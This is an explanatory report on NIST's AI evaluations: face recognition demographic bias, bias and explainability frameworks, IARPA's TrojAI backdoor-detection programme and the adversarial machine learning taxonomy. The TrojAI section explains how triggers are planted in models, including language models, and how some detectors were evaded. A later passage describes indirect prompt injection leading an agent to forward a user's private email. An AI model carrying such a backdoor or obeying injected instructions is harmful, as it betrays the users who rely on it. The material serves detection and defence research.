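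Across most algorithms, false match rates were lowest for people from Eastern Europe and highest for people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia. The gaps were often tenfold to a hundredfold. Grother and colleagues compared a hundredfold gap to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one. Women's false match rates were two to five times as high as men's, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

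In tests on US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. When one algorithm's threshold was set to give white men one false match per 10,000 comparisons, the rate was 47 times as high for American Indian men and 68 times as high for American Indian women. Asian and Black women had rates around ten times as high as white men.

False non-matches varied less between groups than false matches did, usually by less than a factor of three. The best algorithms missed fewer than 0.5 percent of same-person mugshot pairs even when limited to one false match per 100,000 comparisons. Black people had the lowest miss rate of any group in mugshots. In the border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates, and the researchers saw that bright backgrounds often left dark-skinned faces underexposed. Better photography would reduce those misses, but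 it wouldn't remove the false matches, which were common even in good portraits.

### Which algorithms did better, and why

Several algorithms from Chinese developers, including Megvii and Yitu, did not have higher false match rates for East Asian faces. One of Yitu's algorithms, among the most accurate in the test, also had smaller differences for West African faces. In one-to-many search, most algorithms returned more false matches for Black women, but Grother and colleagues could not detect this difference in algorithms from six developers, including the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC. By many measures, NEC's algorithm was the most accurate NIST had tested. So an algorithm could be highly accurate without large differences between demographic groups.

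Chinese developers presumably trained on more Chinese faces, which could explain why some of their algorithms avoided the usual high rate for East Asian faces. Patrick Grother, the lead researcher, called the results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse data might help. Yitu had said in 2017 that its training data included around a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. But algorithms from other Chinese developers, such as SenseTime, had the usual high rate, and those from developers in India and Bangladesh did no better on South Asian faces. Yitu's photographs of Chinese people also don't obviously explain its better results for West Africans.

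The study could not settle the matter because it was a black-box test. NIST did not know what data each developer had trained on and did not retrain any algorithms. The researchers also did not measure skin tone, partly because estimating it would have required another algorithm, which might have had its own biases. They wrote that the reasons for the high rates in African faces were "unknown".

Almost every algorithm had its highest false match rate for Somali faces, and NIST did rule out some explanations. One possible reason was that the files listed some people under two names, so correct matches would be counted as false. But the rate stayed high when the software compared Somalis with Ethiopians, where a duplicate identity would be much less likely. A small sample didn't explain the result either, since there were 1.7 million comparisons among 1,974 Somali men.

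System owners had no easy fix either. Raising the threshold until the worst-off group had an acceptable false match rate would increase false non-matches for everybody. The increase can be large in one-to-many search. For example, one algorithm missed half of the people who were in the database when the threshold was strict enough to allow only one false alarm in 10,000 searches. Another proposal was to use a separate threshold for each group, perhaps based on the traveller's passport. Grother and colleagues thought this would create a black market in stolen passports from the countries with the lowest thresholds.

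### An argument over the same numbers

People who disagreed about face recognition mostly accepted NIST's measurements. Privacy SOS, a civil-liberties website, began its guide to the study by calling it legitimate and its researchers rigorous. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents companies that sell such systems, also relied on the study, but said the technology performed "far more effectively" across racial groups than the press had reported.

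The industry was right that the press had confused two different tasks. Many critics had relied on an MIT study in which two programs got the sex of Black women wrong almost 35 percent of the time. Those programs guess a person's sex from a single photograph, whereas face recognition programs decide whether two photographs show the same person. Grother and colleagues also complained about this confusion. They refused to average their results across algorithms, which they likened to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. The headline claim that face recognition is up to 100 times worse for some people is true of many algorithms and false of others.

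The industry's other argument, that the error rates are small, was weaker. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example in which the false match rate is 0.1 percent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and stresses that 0.1 percent is still a small number. That is small for unlocking a phone, but the rate applies to each comparison, so a search of a million faces at that threshold would produce about 1,000 false matches for a Black woman and 100 for a white man. Neither search would be usable without a stricter threshold, and low error rates can still differ widely between groups.

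The association also noted that NIST tests anything developers send, including early prototypes that nobody would buy. That is a good reason for buyers to look up the particular algorithm they are considering, as NIST recommended. Grother and colleagues also advised owners to measure their algorithm on their own images.

### What developers, buyers and lawmakers did

The tests' clearest effect was on developers. NIST had given them figures on demographic differences since 2017, but with limited success, because their main incentive was to lower their overall miss rate, which they usually used to compare themselves with each other. In the 2019 report, the researchers said they would start reporting accuracy in a way that pushed developers towards equal false match rates. NIST published a report in 2022 on how to summarise the demographic differences, and its *FRTE Demographics* now has a table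 of how each one-to-one algorithm's errors vary by age, sex and race.

Companies then began to compete on these figures. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST* reported in September 2022 that Idemia was advertising near-identical false match rates across groups. In June 2024 the American developer Paravision compared itself with the 25 vendors that had the lowest miss rates. It compared each algorithm's false match rate for the group it handled worst, and said the next best vendor's rate was more than five times its own, according to Biometric Update.

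These are advertisements, and the companies chose the comparisons that suited them, but the underlying numbers were NIST's and anybody could check them. If Paravision's claim was right, large differences remained among the leading vendors four and a half years after the study.

Federal buyers used the results less publicly. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which compares travellers' faces with photographs on file, kept using face recognition after the 2019 study. It defended its use of the technology and pointed to the steps it took to make matches more reliable, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. It also supported a 2021 NIST report on face recognition for air travel.

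Virginia, like Ohio with its cybersecurity law, gave legal force to something that NIST had offered as information. Under a 2022 law, Virginia police may use face recognition only if NIST has evaluated the software in FRVT. The software must have found at least 98 percent of true matches on a relevant set of images, with "minimal" variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

The 98 percent rule is a weak test of accuracy because it sets a minimum for true matches but no maximum for false ones. A vendor can raise its true match rate by lowering the threshold, which also increases false matches. The requirement on variation between groups may help, but the law does not define "minimal" or specify which error it applies to.

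### What the tests leave out

Developers choose whether to enter and what to submit, which may differ from what they sell. According to NIST, the 99 developers in the 2019 study were a majority of the industry, but they did not include Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police as a cloud service. NIST tests algorithms, not finished products, so a good result does not cover the camera, the settings or the version that a police force has installed.

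The photographs in the 2019 study were better than those in many real investigations. The study used no surveillance video or images from the internet, and even its border photographs, which came closest to everyday conditions, showed people deliberately standing in front of a camera. The researchers also could not measure how cameras affected the results or how often a system failed to take a usable picture.

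The study's largest omission is what people do with a match. Police investigators often set the threshold to zero, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, even if the person is not in the database. The false alarm rate is then 100 percent for every group, and differences in false match rates no longer affect how many innocent people appear on the list. The outcome depends on whether the officer reviewing the list picks the wrong face. Grother and colleagues cited evidence that people are often bad at matching faces, and that a reviewer's own race and sex can matter, but they did not study human review.

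In January 2020, a few weeks after the study came out, police in the Detroit area arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed. A search using a still from a shop's security video had returned his driving licence photograph. NIST's tests had not covered images as poor as that one or the way police handled the result, so even a perfect set of FRVT scores would not have shown how likely such an arrest was. Testing for that would mean giving officers real candidate lists and counting their mistakes, which is slower and more expensive than running software on stored photographs.

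### The programme in 2025 and 2026

In July 2023 NIST split FRVT in two. Tests of whether faces match became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Tests of software that analyzes face images in other ways became the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE), which covers tasks such as estimating age, judging image quality, and detecting "morphs", images that blend two people's faces so that both might use the same passport. The new names also distinguish the two kinds of software that people had confused in the argument over bias.

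The split did not change the entry rules. Both programmes run continuously, and a developer may submit to the main tracks once every four months, according to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated April 2025). This limit probably makes it harder to improve a score by trial and error.

Testing stopped for a time in 2025. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported the pause that August, just after NIST published its July results. The age estimation track stayed open, and NIST (2025) issued its twelfth update on 28 August.

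By January 2026 NIST was publishing one-to-one results again. In that month's update, an algorithm from the identity company Entrust ranked 178th at matching visa photographs to border photographs, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) was advertising its latest one-to-many result. As of October, NIST was reporting one-to-one accuracy for six combinations of image types, according to Neurotechnology, another participating developer.

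## How did NIST study bias, explanation and hidden tampering in AI?

In the face recognition tests, NIST knew who was in each photograph, so it could count mistakes. From about 2018 it also worked on properties of AI for which it had no known right answers, such as whether a system treats people fairly or can explain its decisions. Most of this work produced definitions and very few numbers. The exception was a programme on hidden tampering in AI models, where the evaluators did the tampering and so knew the right answers.

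### Three kinds of bias

In June 2021 NIST published *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a draft by Schwartz, Down and colleagues. NIST accepted comments until 10 September, five weeks longer than first planned, and published the final version in March 2022 as Special Publication 1270.

In statistics, bias is an error that keeps pushing a result in the same direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased in this sense. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) starts from this definition but treats it as too narrow to cover the harm that AI can do. In it, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues sort the sources of bias into three kinds:

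- Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions that favour some groups over others, whether or not anybody intends it.
- Statistical and computational bias comes from the data or the algorithm, for example when the training data do not represent the people the system will judge.
- Human bias comes from errors in people's thinking, including the thinking of those who design a system and those who act on its results.

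Suppose a company trains a program to rank job applicants, using records of its past hires. If the records come from only one office, that is a statistical bias, and adding records from the other offices should reduce it. But if the whole company has long recruited from a few expensive universities, the program will learn that habit more accurately from complete records. And if managers assume the computer is right and so read only the top ten names, better records won't change that either.

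This is why Schwartz and colleagues argued that better data alone would not remove bias. Most remedies at the time dealt with computational causes, such as unrepresentative data sets and unfair algorithms. The researchers wanted developers to look at the institutions and people around a system too. According to FedScoop, a government technology news site, their report was the first in which NIST consistently treated AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that their effects depend on people and organisations as well as software.

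The argument is convincing, but it made bias harder to measure. NIST's 2019 face recognition study had found differences in false match rates, a statistical bias it had a procedure for measuring. SP 1270 has no comparable procedure for human or systemic bias. Evaluators could test for human bias by experiment, for instance by giving managers the same applicants in different orders and comparing their choices. Systemic bias is more difficult, because evaluators would first have to agree on what a fair hiring record looks like. NIST described the publication on its *AI Research* page as a first step towards methods.

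### What counts as a good explanation

Companies that use AI to make decisions about people sometimes have to give reasons. US lenders have duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and European data protection law requires some information about automated decisions. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020), NIST published a draft in August 2020 on how to judge such explanations, following a 2019 executive order that told it to plan technical standards to support public trust in AI.

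Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the final version, proposed these principles for any system that is meant to be explainable:

| Principle | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Give evidence or reasons for its results or its process |
| Meaningful | Give explanations that the intended audience can understand |
| Explanation accuracy | Give explanations that correctly reflect how it reached the result |
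| Knowledge limits | Operate only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough |

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a wrong or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The second and third principles do set standards, which can conflict. A complete account of a lending program's calculations might be accurate but useless to an applicant, while "your income is too low" is easy to understand but may leave out most of what the program did.

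A program can also have good decision accuracy but poor explanation accuracy, for example if it correctly refuses a risky loan because of the applicant's postcode but gives income as the reason. The fourth principle covers cases where a system shouldn't give an ordinary answer. Phillips and colleagues gave the example of a bird-identification program that receives a photograph of an apple and should report that it can't find a bird.

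NIST described the principles as a "roadmap for future measurement", and metrics for the second and third were still in development. Testing whether an explanation is meaningful requires a separate study for each audience, since a software developer and a loan applicant want different explanations.

If a lending program's explanation for refusing a loan is the applicant's low income, an evaluator could test it by raising the income in the file and running the program again. But if the applicant's income and postcode were each enough for a refusal, the program would still refuse, even though income was one of its reasons. The evaluator would have to change several inputs at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. This makes it much harder to give an explanation a single score than to count wrong words in a transcript.

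### The proposed trust score

Another 2021 draft, *Artificial Intelligence and User Trust*, was a first attempt to model how a person decides whether to trust an AI (NIST, 2021). People easily accept an AI's advice about music but should presumably be more careful about its advice on cancer. NIST's *Public Comment for Trust and Artificial Intelligence* describes the model as an equation.

The equation draws on nine factors: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. According to SoS-VO's *NIST Proposes Method for Evaluating User Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, users would weigh these differently depending on the task and the risk. The central part of the calculation works roughly like a weighted average:

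Perceived trustworthiness = Σ wᵢ × rᵢ

Here rᵢ is how well the user thinks the system does on factor i, and wᵢ is how much that factor matters to the user for this task, with the weights adding up to one. A user might put little weight on safety for a music app, while accuracy and safety would probably have most of the weight for a medical program.

In *AI User Trust Comments* (2021), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, objected that the draft listed the nine factors without defining them. It noted that a table listed in the contents was missing from the text, and thought the table might have held the definitions. Without them, the public could not tell the factors apart or decide which mattered most. This is a serious problem for a formula, because two people who understand "resiliency" differently would enter different quantities.

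A weighted average also lets strengths hide a dangerous weakness. With equal weights and ratings out of ten, a system that scores ten on eight factors and zero on safety gets 8.9. A user could avoid this by giving safety a very large weight, but would have to know in advance to do so.

The equation's biggest limitation is that it describes how trustworthy a system seems to its user. A smooth, confident program could score well while giving bad advice. It is useful to know how people form these impressions, but a buyer would also need to know whether they are correct, which the equation doesn't measure. NIST left how precisely trust can be measured to later research. The work led to a newer programme on measuring user trust, and NIST now keeps the project's page as a historical record.

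### TrojAI and hidden triggers

Some AI models behave normally until their input contains a particular signal. A model that reads traffic signs might identify stop signs correctly but report a speed limit when a small red shape is stuck on one. The red shape is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is a backdoor or trojan. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding pictures of stop signs with the red shape to the training data and labelling them as speed limits. Ordinary accuracy tests won't find the backdoor because their pictures almost certainly don't contain the trigger.

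This worried the US intelligence agencies, since many organisations use models that somebody else has trained. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect such tampering in finished models. Research began in 2020. Teams from universities and companies wrote the detectors, and NIST tested them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is IARPA's final report on the programme. The people who ran TrojAI and the teams that took part helped write it, so it is not a neutral account, although NIST scored the official entries on secret data.

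The evaluators trained the test models and put triggers in about half of them. In the first round, in June 2020, they released 1,000 image models so that teams could develop their detectors, used 100 for the secret test, and held back another 100 to check whether teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the test. All the rounds together used 19,264 models.

NIST needed test models that were accurate except when the trigger appeared, because a detector might confuse a badly trained model's mistakes with tampering. During training, it also put triggers on the wrong kinds of object and labelled those objects correctly, so that the model learned an exact rule such as "a red shape on a stop sign" rather than reacting to any red shape. Later triggers worked only in one position or one colour, and some changed the tint of the whole picture.

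As in the face recognition tests, teams sent their software to NIST, with each detector in a sealed package. The detector ran on a machine with no internet connection, examined each secret model and returned a probability that it contained a trojan. Teams could submit about twice a day, and the results went on a public leaderboard. Keeping the models secret also stopped researchers from examining them by hand, because doing so would have defeated the purpose of an automatic detector.

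### Scoring the detectors

The first main metric was cross entropy:

CE = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], averaged over the models

Here y is 1 for a tampered model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's estimated probability that the model has been tampered with. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. On a clean model, an answer of 0.9 scores 2.30 and an answer of 0.999 scores 6.91.

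Teams learned to avoid very confident answers, and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities that they could have spent improving their detectors. In August 2020, one team's cross entropy was 6.19, far worse than always answering 0.5, even though its detector was clearly better than chance at telling the two kinds of model apart.

The programme later switched to ROC-AUC (usually shortened to AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If two tampered models score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the tampered model has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

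Two detection methods did best. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is fast but became less reliable on large models. Trigger inversion tries to rebuild the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computing but was arguably more successful. The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in six of the rounds.

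| Round | Type of model | Models in the secret test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in pictures | 144 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Agents moving through a simple game world | 238 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
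| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

The rows don't show steady progress, because each round used different models and triggers. Teams had to do a lot of new work for each type of model, and detectors often fitted the details of one round too closely. NIST warned on the leaderboard that the scores applied only to the data set tested.

### What happened with language models

The perfect score in April 2024 was partly due to how the evaluators had inserted the triggers. They had trained each tampered model to answer one fixed phrase with another, and these words appeared together so often in training that the model would reproduce them. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury".

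A team led from Purdue University used this weakness in a detector called BAIT. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of a hidden response, adds it to a set of ordinary prompts, and checks how the model continues. A normal model's continuations vary with the prompt, but a tampered model tends to write the same sequence whatever the prompt was. BAIT flags this repetition, which lets it find the hidden response without finding the trigger.

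Reese and colleagues also report a test of the detectors on 12 other language models, whose triggers worked less than 95 percent of the time. Four teams' detectors had perfect scores in the original round, but their results on the new models varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. Detectors held up better in an earlier round on question answering, where they typically lost less than 0.05 of AUC on weaker triggers. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that an attacker could hide a trojan from some detectors by accepting that it will sometimes fail.

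For a later round, the evaluators made subtler trojans. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no fixed phrase for a detector to recover.

The programme also tested whether teams could remove a trojan without damaging the model. The main metric was called fidelity:

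Fidelity = (A₁ − A₂)/A₁ × (C₂/C₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C₁ and C₂ are the model's ordinary accuracy before and after. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One method for image models scored at least 0.94. On a leaderboard for language models from around the end of 2024, the best team scored 0.52, a little above the 0.45 of NIST's example program. Reese and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet be sure of removing a trojan completely.

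TrojAI's largest models had about 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers, including the weights), far fewer than frontier models have. The programme did not cover advanced reasoning models or AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, and it did not measure how common trojans are in models that people download.

The second gap affects how useful a detector would be. Half of the test models were tampered with, but the share in real use is presumably much smaller. Most of a detector's flags could therefore be false alarms, as with the X-ray program in the screening clinic. Clean models can also have "natural" trojans, which are accidental weaknesses that look like tampering. For example, a model that has learned to associate cows with grass might detect a cow in any image with enough grass. Detectors often flagged such models. The owner would probably want to know about the weakness,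 but it would not be evidence of an attack.

### Naming the attacks

A hidden trigger is one way to attack an AI system. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and when NIST began work on it, researchers often used different names for the same attack. In October 2019 NIST published a draft called *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (NISTIR 8269). It then reviewed comments on the draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Adversarial Machine Learning*, an archived page from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE.

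Instead of finishing that draft, NIST replaced it with a new report, first published in final form in January 2024. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Three of the main types are:

- Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model, and most of TrojAI's triggers were of this kind.
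- Evasion changes the input to a finished model, for example by altering a few pixels so that it misreads a sign.
- Privacy attacks extract information that should stay secret, such as a person's record from the training data.

NIST (2025) published a revised edition that March, with a reorganised section on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. One attack on these systems is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the system will read. A chatbot that follows them may give a bad answer, and an agent with access to its user's email might forward private messages.

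NIST (2026) released a draft of another edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. It focuses on agents and the defences available to them, and adds an index of attacks on agents.

The taxonomy makes it easier to compare tests, since two laboratories that both report on "evasion" should now mean the same thing. It doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds or how much a defence helps. NIST intends it as a basis for later standards and guides. When the first full edition came out, SecurityWeek reported NIST's warning that there was no foolproof way to protect AI systems.

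In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends to AI the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Those theorems showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presented the proof as support for monitoring and testing AI systems, and updating their defences, for as long as people use them, because passing a security test before release is not enough.

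## What did Congress tell NIST to do in the 2020 Act?

NIST's work on explaining AI followed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, that President Trump signed on 11 February 2019. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to issue, through NIST, a plan for how federal agencies should help develop technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. Less than two years later, Congress wrote AI duties into NIST's statute. Unlike an executive order, which a new president can withdraw, these duties last until Congress changes them.

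### The plan of August 2019

NIST published a request for information on 1 May 2019, held a workshop, and released a draft plan in July. More than 40 organisations commented on the draft, according to Inside Privacy's *AI Update* (2019), and NIST submitted the final version on 9 August.

NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) divides AI standards into nine areas, including terminology, data, metrics, performance testing, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. NIST listed available standards in every area except trustworthiness, but this makes the field look more mature than it was, because several of them came from other technologies. The standard it cited for risk management, for example, was about information security. NIST wrote that standards for AI safety and risk management were still in their "formative stages" and needed more research.

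NIST was also wary of moving too fast. If a committee writes a standard before people understand the technology well, the standard may be unfit for use and hold back better ideas, though companies may already have built around something else if the committee waits too long. The people NIST consulted broadly agreed that ethics should play a part in AI standards, but NIST thought it was unclear how, or whether the science was ready.

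The plan also lists tools that should accompany standards, including benchmarks, metrics, testbeds and ways to audit a system. NIST cited its TREC search evaluations as a successful benchmark programme, along with its tests that help buyers compare emergency response robots. It admitted that these efforts were "limited by being domain-specific" and that AI needed metrics and benchmarks in many more fields.

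NIST made nonbinding recommendations that the government appoint a coordinator for AI standards, support research on measuring trustworthiness, work with companies, and cooperate with like-minded countries. It also defined four levels of agency involvement in standards work, from monitoring to leading, and let each agency choose its level.

### A House bill and a defence act

On 12 March 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced a bill to coordinate federal work on AI. Two more members from each party joined them. McLaughlin (2020), in *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership*, put the bill's cost at nearly $6.5 billion over five years, including about $391 million for NIST.

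Amazon Web Services and the software trade group BSA were among the bill's endorsers, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). Amazon had not entered NIST's 2019 face recognition study, and the bill would not have required it to enter another.

The bill's sponsors saw the same problem as NIST. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) includes a finding that there was "a lack of standards and benchmarking" for evaluating AI systems before and after deployment.

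The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), but most of its ideas became law through the annual defence act. Members often attach other legislation to the defence act because Congress passes one every year. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered an amendment based on the bill while the House Armed Services Committee was working on the act, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA*. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body Congress created in 2018, also influenced the result.

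President Trump vetoed the defence act in December 2020 over matters unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, and the AI provisions became law that day. The Act's deadlines run from that date. One entry in NIST's list of its mandates wrongly gives the date as 1 January 2020, ten weeks before Johnson and Lucas introduced their bill.

### What NIST must do and what it may do

Section 5301 of the Act added a section called "Standards for artificial intelligence" to NIST's statute. In American statutes, "shall" normally creates a duty and "may" gives permission. The table sorts the provisions, as they now stand in the U.S. Code, by which of these words Congress used. It also includes section 5302, which creates a separate duty to consult.

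| Provision | Wording | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Shall | Advancing frameworks, guidelines and methods for AI, and supporting three kinds of work by others or by NIST itself | None |
| Supporting activities | May | Measurement research, data sets, research institutes, voluntary standards, contracts | None |
| Risk management framework | Shall | A voluntary framework for trustworthy AI, with periodic updates | 1 January 2023 |
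| Standards bodies | Shall | Taking part in the development of AI standards | None |
| Data sharing | Shall | Guidance on voluntary arrangements for sharing data | 1 January 2022 |
| Data set documentation | Shall | Best practices for data sets used to train AI | 1 January 2022 |
| Testbeds (from August 2022) | May | Facilities for testing AI, including for weaknesses | None |
| Outreach (section 5302) | Shall | Consulting researchers, companies, governments and civil society | None |

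The mission has four parts. NIST must advance "collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines" and related methods for AI. It must also "support the development of" a risk-mitigation framework for deploying AI, standards that promote trustworthy AI, and standards for testing training data and applications for bias. The bias duty comes closer to testing than any other compulsory part of section 5301, but it concerns how people should test, so NIST could comply without testing any systems.

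Benchmarks fall under the supporting activities. The Director may support measurement research, "which may include" nine subjects. One is the safety and robustness of AI, including its ability to withstand adversarial attacks. Another is "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks" for accuracy, transparency and safety assurance. The list also covers privacy, computer chips, data management, scientific uses of AI, documentation of models and systems, and anything else the Director considers critical to trustworthy AI.

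The word "may" appears twice here, so the Director can choose whether to do measurement research at all and, if so, whether to include benchmarks. The House bill instead used "shall" for the whole list, including benchmarks and safety assurance, and for producing data sets. Congress made this work optional but kept the House bill's authorized sums, which rose from $64 million for 2021 to $93.7 million for 2025. One possible reason for the change is that NIST could not have carried out every item if the money never came.

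The Act describes the framework in more detail than NIST's other duties. The framework had to set out best practices for developing trustworthy AI, judging its trustworthiness and reducing its risks. It also had to include case studies and common definitions for a dozen terms, including safety, robustness, fairness and ethics. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, noted that ethics and fairness were not usually part of NIST's work. The House bill had asked for definitions of "aspects and levels" of trustworthiness. Congress dropped "levels", so NIST had to describe what trustworthiness consists of but did not have to propose a scale for it. The Act bars the framework from requiring anyone to use a particular product or service.

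The two data duties are narrower. NIST had to write guidance to help companies, federal agencies and federally funded research centres set up voluntary data-sharing arrangements. It also had to develop standards for data sets, including how to record where the data came from, why it was collected, what uses were allowed, and which groups of people it included or left out. This information would let a buyer of the chest X-ray program, for instance, see that its training images included no children. NIST also had to write standards for the privacy and security of data about people.

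Two provisions elsewhere in the Act come closer to the concerns that people later had about frontier models. The first lets federal agencies fund AI research institutes, which are partnerships between public and private organisations. Under the U.S. Code, an institute may use the money for testbeds "designed to enable users to evaluate artificial intelligence systems prior to deployment". Such a user might be a hospital deciding whether to install a program, and the clause gives no agency a say over a model's release. The other provision mentions "progress toward artificial general intelligence", usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), makes this one of the subjects on which a new advisory committee advises the president, and does not include it in NIST's duties.

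### What the CHIPS and Science Act added

In August 2022 Congress added the testbed provision through the CHIPS and Science Act, a law mainly about making computer chips in the United States. Under the provision, the Director "may establish testbeds", including virtual ones, to support robust and trustworthy AI. These can include testbeds for studying the weaknesses and conditions that lead AI systems to fail or leave them open to attack. NIST's list of mandates describes this as a direction to establish testbeds, but the law only permits NIST to do so.

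Another part of the CHIPS and Science Act does say that the Director "shall" continue supporting AI and carry out the activities of the 2020 Act, including by expanding NIST's staff and research infrastructure. This probably means that the Director should carry out those activities on the terms of the 2020 Act, under which many are optional. It could also be read as making the optional activities compulsory, but then Congress would have had little reason to use "may" for testbeds in the same law.

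### What NIST delivered

NIST published the framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the deadline. Its record on the other duties was mixed.

NIST easily met the duty to consult because it was already holding workshops and publishing drafts for comment. Elham Tabassi, a senior official in its information technology laboratory, became the government's coordinator for AI standards, a role NIST had proposed in 2019. In April 2021 a working group began to coordinate the standards work of different agencies. Tabassi also sent agencies a questionnaire. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated 1 March 2022, describes their direct participation in AI standards as minimal. Some agencies replied that greater involvement would be valuable but they lacked the resources.

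NIST published SP 1270, its report on bias, in March 2022. That autumn, in *Trustworthy AI*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Tabassi called the report's guidance preliminary and said NIST was beginning a project on bias in lending decisions. The Act required NIST only to support the development of standards. This work counts as such support, but it had not yet produced a standard way to test for bias.

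NIST appears to have missed both deadlines on data. Its March 2022 report came two months after the deadlines and mentions neither the data sharing guidance nor the best practices for data sets. The omission isn't proof, because Congress had asked for a report on the 2019 plan. But the report, which was itself about eight months late, does describe a May 2021 workshop on secure data sharing, and that passage would have been the obvious place to mention finished guidance. Tabassi testified that a federal committee NIST co-chaired was still drafting a national strategy on sharing data while protecting privacy.

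NIST has since published work close to what the Act required on data sets. In March 2025 it announced the Zero Drafts project, in which it collects suggestions on a topic and writes a thorough first draft of a standard. It then gives the draft to a private-sector committee, INCITS/AI, which may propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The project's first full draft, on documenting AI data sets and models, came out in July 2026, about four and a half years after the deadline in the Act. The draft was open for comment until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).

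*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for data sets and another for models. The draft uses "shall" differently from Congress, to mark what a company must do if it claims to follow the standard, but no company has to make that claim. The foreword attributes the choice of topic to suggestions from the public and does not mention the 2020 Act.

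Even a final version would lack much of the detailed advice on filling in the templates, which NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) left to a later document. Amironesei and Dunietz also exclude whole AI systems, because they think there is too little established practice to build on. The templates therefore don't cover the separate filters that often check what a chatbot's underlying model writes. A company could document its model exactly as the draft asks and leave out the filters that stop the chatbot from giving dangerous answers.

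The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* describes a 2026 bill that would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data to train AI. The bill overlaps with the work on data sets that Congress asked for by January 2022, but it covers only data from federal agencies.

### Could NIST already test frontier models?

Congress had given NIST wide permission to study AI, which was largely enough for it to test frontier models without any new law. The Act defines AI broadly enough to include these models. The Director may support research on the safety, security and control of AI systems, and may sign contracts, research agreements and grants. NIST had been testing commercial face recognition software for two decades before the Act, so it hardly needed a special clause to test another kind of program.

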